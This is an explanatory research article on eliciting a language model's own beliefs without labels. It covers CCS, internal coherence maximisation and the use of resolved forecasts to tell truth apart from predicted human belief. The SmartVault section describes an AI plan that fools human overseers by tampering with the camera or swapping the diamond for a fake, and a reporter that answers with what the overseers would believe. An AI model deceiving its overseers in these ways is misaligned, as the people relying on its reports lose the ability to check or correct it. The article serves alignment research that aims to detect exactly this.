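# Using outcomes nobody knows yet to separate truth from predicted human belief in label-free elicitation

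## Why can consistency alone not separate truth from what people would believe?

Label-free, or unsupervised, elicitation is a family of methods for recovering what an AI model takes to be true without human labels of true and false. Developers normally train language models on such labels or on human ratings of the model's answers, which works as long as people can check the answers. When they can't, training rewards whatever the raters accept, including mistakes they don't notice. Models also learn misconceptions during pretraining, the earlier stage in which they learn to predict a huge body of human text. The text contains people's misconceptions, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce them.

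Label-free methods rely on true answers being consistent with each other, whether or not anyone can check them. A claim and its negation cannot both be true, and two wordings of the same claim are either both true or both false. A consistency objective is a score that rewards answers for being consistent in these ways. The hope is that few things inside a model besides its own view of the facts will score well on it. But an obvious rival is predicted human belief, the model's estimate of what people would say about a claim, as opposed to its own estimate of whether the claim is true.

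### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration. A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. The building has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system uses a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. A search procedure checks many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to human evaluators. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others produce equally good footage by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera.

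But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast the footage correctly afterward. The natural fix is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner trains the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened.

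Two different reporters would have the same loss in that training, because they give the same answers on the easy cases. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool the viewer, which is the case the owner wanted a reporter for. If the people who labelled the easy cases made any mistakes, the human simulator would have the lower loss, because it copies the mistakes.

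### Contrast-consistent search

Consistency seems promising because checking it doesn't require labels on the hard cases. The best-known early attempt to use it is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied to language models' internal activations in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

1. Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (call this text x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). This is a contrast pair. One of the two texts is true and the other is false.
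2. Feed both texts to the model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the vector of activations that each one produces.
3. Normalise. The two vectors differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so subtract the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No".
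4. Train a small probe on the normalised vectors v: p(x) = σ(θ·v(x) + b). The function σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and p(x) is supposed to be the probability that x is true. Training adjusts only θ and b.

The training signal is the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Neither the consistency loss nor the confidence loss is useful alone, because a probe that carries no information can bring either one to zero. Outputting 0.5 for everything gives a consistency loss of zero, and outputting 0 for everything gives a confidence loss of zero. Both losses are zero only when the probe gives 1 to one member of each pair and 0 to the other.

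The two losses don't determine which member of each pair is true. They stay the same if p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are swapped throughout, so a probe for "true" and a probe for "false" are equally good solutions. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the answer key and kept the better one. They also sketched a way to choose between the readings without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false, so their conjunction is also false, and the side where the probe puts the conjunction is the "false" side.

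CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. The models included GPT-J and T5, so these numbers are dated, but the idea behind CCS and the objection to it are still relevant.

### The symmetry argument

Let T(x) be the probability that the model itself gives to a claim x, and H(x) the probability that it expects people to give. Write ¬x for the negation of x and x′ for a paraphrase. Suppose that both obey the usual rules:

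T(¬x) = 1 − T(x) and T(x′) = T(x)

H(¬x) = 1 − H(x) and H(x′) = H(x)

A pure consistency objective is a sum of penalties R₁ + R₂ + …, one for each rule, and each penalty is zero when the answers obey its rule. The total is zero for both T and H, and adding more rules that both obey leaves it at zero. A rule can only help if T obeys it and H breaks it.

Take the popular misconception that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with made-up but reasonable probabilities.

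| | T (the model's own estimate) | H (predicted human belief) |
|---|---|---|
| "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "Lightning sometimes strikes the same place twice" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "A spot that lightning has hit is safe from another strike" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Consistency loss, claim against negation | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence loss | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Gap between the claim and its paraphrase | 0 | 0 |

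The conjunction trick can't separate T from H either. If the lightning claim is joined to "Paris is in France", the conjunction is false under T, because the lightning claim is false, and true under H, because both claims are true. Both sets of answers are coherent. The trick separates T from its mirror image, in which every answer flips, but H agrees with T on Paris and on most other things.

The tie in the table also depends on T and H giving equally extreme probabilities. Suppose the model's own estimate were 0.3 for the claim and 0.7 for its negation. T would then have a confidence loss of 0.09, compared with 0.0025 for H, and CCS would select the popular error because people are more certain of it than the model is of the truth.

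Consistency checks can weed out sloppy versions of human belief, because real people contradict themselves. Many would repeat the saying about lightning and also agree that tall towers get hit again and again, so H would fail a check that links the two claims, while T would pass. But a reporter need not copy people's raw opinions and can instead answer as a careful person would after sorting out the contradictions. Christiano and colleagues model the human simulator this way, as inference within a person's own picture of the world, which makes it coherent by construction. Sorting out contradictions leads to the truth only when people already hold the evidence that contradicts the error. People have that evidence about the towers, but the vault's owner, looking at flawless footage of a fake diamond, has no evidence that it is fake.

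Christiano and colleagues consider consistency checks for the reporter and write, "We suspect that there is always some cheating strategy." They argue that if there were none, consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas in practice people also need a preference for simple models that have worked before to choose between consistent stories. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open that some check might make cheating require more computation than direct translation. The symmetry argument doesn't exclude this, since it concerns the score and not the computation needed to achieve it.

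### From two candidates to any number

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always zero. With N questions there are 2ᴺ ways to choose h, including T and H, and all of them have zero loss.

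Their second theorem covers probes that output intermediate values. Start from any probe and any target classifier, and on each question where they disagree, replace both of the probe's outputs by one minus themselves. The new probe agrees with the target everywhere, and its loss has not changed. (This needs a small repair to the confidence loss, which in its original form rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.)

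Both theorems are about which probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of these functions, and training may never find them. In that case, if anything picks out truth, it is the probe's limited form, the prompt or the training procedure. The stated rationale for CCS, that truth has a structure few other features share, then no longer supports the method. Farquhar and colleagues expected training to settle on the most prominent feature in the activations, and their experiments examined this.

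In the crudest experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt and ran CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They also ran two generic methods that don't use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means clustering. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS runs had sorted the reviews by the random word, and some of the CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy.

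The next experiment is closer to predicted human belief. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and added that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The unsupervised methods recovered Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have tracked only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

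A third set-up removes that explanation, because the prompt never states Alice's view of the case in question. It shows her classifying texts by topic and getting every text about a company wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, and results for T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, were accurate throughout. The evidence that these methods pick up an unstated opinion is therefore limited to one method on one model, while there is much broader evidence that they pick up whatever is prominent. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answers were in the activations even when the unsupervised methods failed to find them.

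CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than would be expected from their accuracies, even though PCA does not use consistency. The consistency loss therefore seems to have contributed little even where CCS succeeded.

Farquhar and colleagues think a richer set of consistency checks would rule out the banana/shed feature but not Alice's opinion, because a representation of anyone's beliefs has the consistency properties of knowledge more or less automatically. Burns had suggested that there would be few enough truth-like features to list and tell apart. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from separate features for the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

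### Internal coherence maximisation

A later method adds something that is not a logical check. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels at once, using a score they call mutual predictability. Hide one label, show the pretrained model all the other labelled examples, and read off the probability it gives to the hidden label. Do this for each example in the set D and add up the logarithms:

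P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

The score is high when the labels collectively express one concept that the model can pick up from examples. It has a trivial solution of its own, which is to give every example the same label. To block that, the full objective subtracts I(D), the number of contradictions between pairs of labels, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both "True":

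U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

with α between 20 and 50. Finding the best labelling exactly is infeasible beyond about a thousand examples, so internal coherence maximisation (ICM) searches for a good one. It starts from a handful of random labels, typically eight. At each step it draws an example, gives it the label that the model finds likelier in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if U goes up. If U goes down it may still keep the change, with a probability that shrinks as the drop gets larger and as the search goes on. The model then trains on the labels that result.

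Wen and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, for Llama 3 models:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Judging which reply is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdworkers' labels) |
| Guessing an author's gender from blog posts | not reported | 79.7 | 80.5 |

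They also used a scaled-up variant to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

These results are strong, but most of them don't show whether the method finds T or H. The answer key for Alpaca is a majority vote of four people, so on that task human opinion is the truth by definition. A reward model, which scores replies by how good they seem, judged the Claude assistant. Author gender is a better test because its answer key is factual and human annotators scored only 60%. But annotators that close to guessing hardly share a firm belief that the method could mistake for the truth.

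TruthfulQA's questions target popular misconceptions, so H and T should disagree there, yet ICM's answers matched T 90.9% of the time. This is an apparent counterexample to the claim that consistency always collapses into popular opinion. The most likely explanation is that people had already identified these misconceptions, as they must have to build the benchmark, and that corrections are common in the text models learn from. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out that the consistency rule also leaked information, because it grouped the candidate answers to a question by whether they shared the same correct label. If all the candidates are false, the rule allows only all-true or all-false, so one blatantly wrong answer reveals the rest. It is unclear how much of the 90.9% this leak accounts for.

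The symmetry argument needs adjusting for ICM, because I(D) still gives T and H the same score but P(D) generally doesn't. Suppose there are 100 claims, and the pretrained model recovers a hidden label with probability 0.8 when the other labels follow T and 0.9 when they follow H. Then P(D) is about −22.3 for T and −10.5 for H, so ICM selects human belief. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would select truth. ICM therefore breaks the tie in favour of whichever concept the pretrained model predicts better from examples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of this in which ICM and several related methods all optimise coherence, with the pretrained model as the prior. That prior comes largely from human writing, so on a question where most of the writing is wrong, there is no particular reason to expect it to favour the truth.

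Wen and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. No model could predict this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

Shrivastava and colleagues then found that much simpler procedures come close to ICM's reported results. On Alpaca and GSM8K, they nearly matched those results by taking the model's first guesses, forcing them to be consistent and training on them. They could not reproduce ICM on Alpaca with the published code and original settings, because the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Matching the performance of a few thousand correct labels therefore seems fairly easy on these datasets. They see no strong reason to expect the simple methods to bring out superhuman knowledge, because the methods may fail where some consistent and salient human beliefs are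 wrong. Their own datasets contained no prevalent feature more salient than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that did, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and none of the techniques they tried performed reliably well.

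## How does an outcome nobody knows yet tell them apart?

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, thought a search for consistent answers might find predicted human belief instead of the model's own view. In 2022 he sketched a way to separate the two in future models that know more than people. His method depends on four hypotheses.

1. Such a model has only a few truth-like features, meaning features that satisfy the consistency rules. Whether a claim is true and whether people would call it true are both useful for predicting text. Whether Bill Gates in particular would call it true is rarely useful, so the model won't compute it unless the prompt brings him up.
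2. Researchers can list these features. They find one with a method like CCS, then search for another that has a low loss but doesn't correlate with the first, and so on.
3. The model's own view is on the list.
4. A little extra information is enough to pick it out. One bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, chooses between two candidates, and ten bits choose among 1,024. Burns expected to need one to three.

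A commenter challenged the claim that the list is short. Suppose a network gives each of d facts its own direction in the activations and reverses that direction when the fact is negated. Any choice of plus or minus signs for the d directions then produces a combined direction that obeys the negation rule, so there are 2ᵈ of them. The commenter doubted that real networks store single facts this way, but did expect them to store groups of facts, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, which can combine the same way. Another commenter replied that a network doesn't have enough parameters for exponentially many features. The two were using "features" differently, since the exponential count includes every direction that a CCS-style search could find, whether or not the network uses it.

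The list may also not include the model's own view, in which case no amount of extra information can select it. Burns put the probability at 75–80% that future models will represent the truth of such claims much as current models represent that of simpler ones, or that developers could easily modify them to do so.

Burns proposed supplying the last bit with hard questions that only the model can answer. On these, H should be near 50/50, because people don't know the answers, and T should be close to 0 or 1. A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they believe they have all the relevant information, and H would then be as close to 0 or 1 as T. Burns replied that researchers can restrict the test to questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work.

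The test only checks whether the answers are confident, and many wrong answers are confident too. T's mirror image is exactly as confident as T but always favors the wrong answer. Burns mentioned another candidate, the model's estimate of what a misaligned AI system would say, and thought it would be harder to tell apart from T.

Once an outcome is known, we can check whether a prediction was correct as well as confident. Another commenter suggested collecting scientific claims that are undecided but likely to be settled soon, and using CCS to predict which are true. The commenter proposed this as a way to evaluate CCS, since Burns had said that a lack of good evaluations was holding the work back. The same procedure can also be used to choose between T and H.

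### Scoring an answer against an outcome

An outcome target is a recorded result that no human knows when the model answers. Take the claim "This drug trial will meet its main goal." Each candidate gives a probability, which the researchers write down, and the trial's result comes out some months later. The result has to be unknown in advance because, if it were already public, T and H would both be near certainty and comparing them would not tell them apart. Before it is public, H can contain only what people expect, while T can also contain anything else the model has worked out.

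The researchers then need a way to score the probabilities. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability q and the result y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (q − y)²

Lower scores are better. If the event's actual probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

A forecaster who states p itself has an expected score of p − p². The expected excess loss from stating q instead is the difference between the two:

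(q² − 2pq + p) − (p − p²) = (q − p)²

This is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score with this property strictly proper. A forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating the probability it actually holds. For events with more than two possible results, *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities, so multiple-choice questions work the same way.

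Some natural-looking scores, such as the plain distance |q − y|, don't have this property. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) considers a forecaster whose actual estimate is 0.6. Stating 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and exaggerating to 0.65 raises it to 0.2425, an increase of 0.0025, or 0.05², as the formula predicts. Under plain distance, the same exaggeration lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, and claiming certainty would lower it to 0.40. Plain distance would therefore favour an overconfident rival over T whenever the rival was on the right side of 0.5.

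The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. But it is infinite if a forecaster gave that outcome probability zero. CCS trains its probes to output numbers close to 0 or 1, so one mistake could decide the whole comparison. The Brier score is never more than 1 per question, so it is safer here.

Predd and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why outcomes can succeed where consistency fails. A set of forecasts is coherent if all of its probabilities could come from a single probability distribution. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 55% chance of any rain at all. This is incoherent, because heavy rain is also rain. It has a worse total Brier score than the coherent forecast of 60% and 90% in all three possible cases:

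| What happens | 60% and 90% | 95% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Light rain | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| No rain | 1.17 | 1.205 |

We can reject the incoherent forecast before we know the weather. By the theorem, the same is true of every incoherent forecast, because some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. But no forecast scores at least as well as a different coherent forecast in every possible world. T and H are both coherent, so each scores better than the other in at least one possible world, and only an observation can show which world is the actual one.

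The comparison favours whichever candidate is closer to p, which may not be T. Suppose that p is 0.7, people say 0.6 (H), and an overconfident model believes 0.95 (T). The expected excess loss is 0.01 for H and 0.0625 for T, so the comparison would favour H. Outcomes identify the model's own view only on subjects where the model forecasts better than people. Waghmare and Ziegel note that when both forecasters are imperfect, different proper scores can rank them differently even with unlimited data, so researchers should choose the score before they see results.

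### How many questions are needed

A single outcome is weak evidence. Take questions on which H is 0.5 and T is 0.8, and suppose T is correct, so p is also 0.8. H scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, while T scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. H's score minus T's is therefore 0.21 with probability 0.8 and −0.39 with probability 0.2. This difference averages 0.09, which matches (0.5 − 0.8)², but its standard deviation is 0.24, more than twice as large.

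Over n independent questions, the total gap has an average of 0.09n and a standard deviation of 0.24√n. The researchers pick the wrong candidate if the total is negative, which has about a 2% chance of happening when the average is two standard deviations above zero. Setting 0.09n equal to 2 × 0.24√n gives n = 28.4, so 29 questions are enough. H has the better total on 29 questions only if 18 or fewer of the events happen, and an exact calculation gives that a probability of 2.0%.

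If T and H differ by d on every question and T is correct, the average gap is d² and the standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)). A 2% error then requires about 16p(1 − p)/d² questions.

| T (and p) | H | Average gap | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 29 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | about 1,600 |

In the top row, people are confident and wrong. Burns's confidence test fails in this case, but outcomes tell the candidates apart most easily here. In the bottom row, the model knows only slightly more than people do, and the number of questions needed is impractical for most purposes. Researchers can compute every candidate's answers before any result arrives, so they can save effort by choosing questions on which the candidates disagree strongly.

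Now take Burns's larger figure of 1,024 candidates, which leaves 1,023 rivals to T. Suppose that each rival's gap to T has the same average and spread as in the middle row. The chance that at least one of them scores better than T is no more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total near 5%, each rival's chance has to be about 0.005%, which requires the average gap to be 3.9 standard deviations above zero. This takes about 108 questions. (The normal approximation is somewhat optimistic that far into the tail. For rivals that always say 0.5, the exact probabilities give about 125.)

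A list with a thousand rivals needs only about four times as many outcomes as a list with one, and each doubling of the list adds roughly ten more. The number stays small if Burns is right that the list is short. If there are 2ᵈ candidates and d is in the thousands, it rises to tens of thousands, and real rivals would often be closer to T than the ones in this example. No number of outcomes can eliminate a rival that predicts them as well as T does.

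### Correlated outcomes

All of these numbers depend on the outcomes being independent. Suppose the 29 questions are whether each of 29 retailers will increase its profits next quarter. T's estimate of 0.8 may be reasonable for each, but a single recession would keep most of them from increasing profits and give T a terrible total.

If every pair of gaps has the same correlation ρ, then n questions are worth about

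n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 29 retailers are worth 7.6 independent questions, and the chance of choosing wrongly increases from 2% to about 15%. Adding more retailers hardly helps. The formula approaches 1/ρ, which is 10 here, so even thousands of retailers would leave an error of about 12%.

Adding questions from other fields and periods is much better than adding more from the same ones, because the correlation then stays within groups. For example, 29 groups of ten questions, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, are worth about 53 independent questions. Paraphrases and negations of a claim resolve together, so they count as one question here, even though a consistency objective uses each separately.

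### Training, selection and checking

Researchers can use outcomes to train a probe, to select among finished candidates, or to check the final choice. The sample sizes above apply directly only to selection.

For training, they can add the outcomes to the loss:

total loss = consistency loss + λ × average Brier score on resolved questions

The weight λ sets how much the outcomes count. Training on a proper score is standard practice. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that minimising its average over a sample is a general way to estimate probabilities, and that maximum likelihood, the most common method in statistics, is the special case with the logarithmic score. In a post called *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues suggested a similar mixture, which adds some labelled statements, such as "1+1=2", to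 the CCS loss.

The research group EleutherAI reported on VINC-S, a method of this kind that a team developed in spring 2023. It finds a direction in the activations using four terms with adjustable weights: the spread of scores across statements, agreement between paraphrases, opposition between a claim and its negation, and labelled examples. The team tested it on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

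Averaged over all layers of the models, the best settings reached 0.648 with standardised prompts, and they gave no weight to negation consistency. The labelled term alone reached 0.63, and an equal mixture of spread and negation consistency 0.611. The team called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. The experiments used ordinary labels with known answers, so they don't directly test outcomes nobody knows yet, but they suggest that adding consistency terms to a supervised signal may gain very little.

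Training also needs far more outcomes than selection does. A linear probe on a model with 4,096 activations per position has 4,096 weights, so it can usually fit any pattern of results on a few dozen questions, even a random one. A perfect fit to 29 outcomes would therefore be no evidence that the probe had found T.

Selection avoids this problem because the candidates are fixed before the outcomes arrive. A label-free method narrows the search to these candidates, and the outcomes supply only the few bits of information needed to choose among them that consistency can't provide. However, selection can't improve a poor candidate.

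As a final check, researchers hold back some outcomes until they have fixed everything about the probe, then compare its score on them with that of human forecasts. This gives a fair estimate of how well the probe does on questions like these, though it doesn't improve the probe. In the discussion of Burns's sketch, a commenter argued that if a method needs labels to perform well, its users should probably assume it has overfitted to them. The commenter was unsure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels, or the other way round. Burns doubted that consistency would add much as validation, and the symmetry argument supports him, since a probe for H would also pass a consistency check.

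A check is only reliable if the developers don't keep retrying it. If they modify the probe after a failure and test it on the same outcomes again, they are selecting among candidates, and each attempt adds another one. If a useless probe has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in 20 independent attempts is 33%. For the same reason, outcomes used for training or selection are unsuitable for the check. When outcomes are scarce, it seems best to use them for selection and checking, and to train on other signals.

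### Which side means "true"

Outcomes also determine the direction of the probe, which the CCS loss leaves open. Burns and colleagues used the answer key to pick the better direction, so the reported accuracy on a test could never fall below 50%. EleutherAI also used labelled examples, because its method finds a line through the activations but not which end is "true". If outcomes are used instead, nobody has to know the correct answers when the probe gives its own.

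This takes few questions because the two readings are usually far apart. If T is 0.8 and correct, its mirror image is 0.2, and their scores differ by 0.36 on average. With nine independent questions of this kind, the mirror image scores better only if at least five of the nine likely events fail to happen, which has a probability of 2.0%. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every answer p into 1 − p, so the whole probe needs only one choice of direction. Once the resolved questions have determined that direction, it applies to every other claim.

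### Replacing the confidence loss

The confidence loss in CCS is unsuitable for forecasts because it relies on one statement in each pair being clearly true. Hänni and colleagues give the example "My next coin toss will land heads." The correct probabilities for this statement and its negation are both 0.5, which gives a confidence loss of 0.25. A probe that assigns 1 to the statement and 0 to its negation has a confidence loss of zero.

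Adding outcomes to the loss doesn't fully correct this. Suppose that the probe obeys the negation rule exactly, so that it gives q to a claim and 1 − q to its negation. For q of at least 0.5, the expected loss per question is

(1 − q)² + λ(q − p)² + a constant

and its minimum is at q = (1 + λp)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the probe should answer 0.9 for an event whose probability is 0.8. For a coin toss it should answer 0.75 (or 0.25, which has the same loss). A larger λ reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

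The distortion can also cause the wrong candidate to be selected. Suppose the model's own estimate is correct at 0.6, but the confidence loss has pushed the probe's output to 0.99. The probe's expected Brier score is 0.24 + 0.39² = 0.39. H, at 0.5, has a lower expected score of 0.25 and would be selected, even though the model's own estimate was better than people's. Burns and colleagues list calibration among the improvements that CCS needs. Researchers would have to rescale each candidate's probabilities on a separate set of outcomes before comparing them.

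Without the confidence loss, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. Hänni and colleagues suggest replacing that loss with more of the rules of probability. For any two claims P and Q, either both are true, only P is, only Q is, or neither is, so the probabilities of these four combinations must sum to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything breaks this rule, because its four outputs sum to 2. But a probe could assign 0.25 to each combination, as if P and Q were independent coin tosses. These probabilities obey the rule and still contain no information. Adding more rules of the same kind can't exclude them, because they form a coherent probability distribution.

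Another option is EleutherAI's spread term, which favours directions along which the scores vary a lot across statements, so an individual answer can stay near the middle. The term proved important in the team's experiments, although they had suspected it was unprincipled and therefore not useful. But it still favours whatever varies most in the activations, which can be irrelevant, as the random words at the end of the film reviews showed.

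The Brier score on resolved questions is the most direct replacement. Always answering 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.25 per question, which is worse than the 0.16 T gets on events with a probability of 0.8. On a fair coin toss, 0.5 gives the best expected score. Confidence therefore improves the probe's expected score only when that confidence is justified.

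## How well do resolved forecasts work as the outcome?

Comparing T with H requires a steady supply of questions whose answers nobody knows when the model gives its probability but anyone can look up later. Public events are the most plentiful source. Researchers already use thousands of these questions to test and train AI forecasters, and that work is the best available evidence on how well outcome targets work in practice.

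### From question to score

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a real question about tariffs that illustrates the procedure.

1. Write a question with a deadline. Theirs asks whether the Trump administration will officially announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before March 1, 2026. The question also needs a rule for awkward cases. For another question, on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, the rule demanded a signed written agreement and excluded informal understandings.
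2. Fix a cutoff date, here January 15, 2026.
3. Hide all later evidence. The model sees only news articles published on or before the cutoff.
4. Record the model's answer, which is a probability.
5. Resolve the question. The resolver reads articles published after the cutoff and records yes or no.
6. Score the probability against that record, for example with the Brier score.

To compare T with H, researchers would also record what people expected at the cutoff. A convenient measure is the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 36 cents, the implied probability is about 36%. A model that predicts people's beliefs well should give a probability close to the market's, though the price isn't H itself.

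The safest cutoff date is today, because no person or document contains the answer yet, so it can't leak to the model. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, runs a benchmark called FutureEval that gives AI models open questions with a standard prompt and scores their answers as the events happen. The drawback, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, is that the wait can last months or years. People who want thousands of outcomes to train on usually use events that have already happened and hide the results from the model, which forecasters call backtesting.

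### What "unknown" has to mean for past events

People already know how past events turned out, so researchers can't require an outcome that no human knows. They can require that the model's weights, the documents it reads, the wording of the question, the choice of questions and anything else that shapes the model's answer don't depend on the outcome. The human belief used for comparison must also date from the cutoff.

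If the outcome leaks, the comparison can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose the evidence at the cutoff justified a probability of 0.7 and the event then happened. A reporter that uses only that evidence answers 0.7 and gets a Brier score of 0.09. A reporter that answers with what people believe today gives 0.99, because everyone has since heard the news, and gets a better score of 0.0001. Besides inflating scores, as it does on an ordinary benchmark, a leak would therefore make predicted human belief look like the truth.

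Paleka and colleagues found leaks at every stage of published backtests. One is that the mere fact that a question has resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions that would have resolved by the test date whichever answer was correct.

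Questions written after the event have a different flaw. They can hint at the answer, because news reports are mostly about things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of that dataset consists of questions this specific, though they admit the judgment is subjective. Even weak classifiers answered over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly by picking up on such hints.

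Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked only for pages from before 2020, the results were about US politics. The first had the wrong date. Another was about the Electoral College, which is relevant to that query only because of what happened on January 6, 2021. A filter that removes pages mentioning later events wouldn't catch a page like this, since the page itself may be old and only its ranking reflects later events. A fixed archive with reliable dates solves the problem of wrong dates, and a search method that contains no learned knowledge solves the ranking problem, though its results would probably be worse.

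A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about any meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model gave the correct date of their meeting, November 15. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody later adds news to its system prompt.

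Paleka and colleagues' last concern matters most for telling T from H. Many questions stay open for years on forecasting sites that show the crowd's probability and people's reasoning. A model can read these in training or find them by searching, and copy them. The cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the forecasts predate it. A model that copies the crowd will score about as well as the crowd, and its answer will be human belief even though no outcome has leaked. Paleka and colleagues suggest that benchmarks measure how much a system improves on the crowd, which we can do here by subtracting T's score from H's on each question.

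Backtests can mislead even without leaks, because correlated outcomes reward gambling. For example, if the questions are about US policy in 2025 and the cutoff is before the 2024 election, an honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. A forecaster that treats one winner as certain will do much better half the time and much worse the other half. If researchers compare many forecasters on this one set of questions, the top scorer will probably be one that gambled and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate test periods, each with its own cutoff, so that no single event decides the results of all of them.

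### Training on outcomes

Three recent studies trained language models on resolved events using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, each answer gets a score once the outcome is available, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose the event happened and the model had given four probabilities for it, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their logarithmic scores are −1.20, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.22, which average −0.66. Training reinforces the reasoning behind 0.8, which scored 0.44 above average, and discourages the reasoning behind 0.3, which scored 0.55 below.

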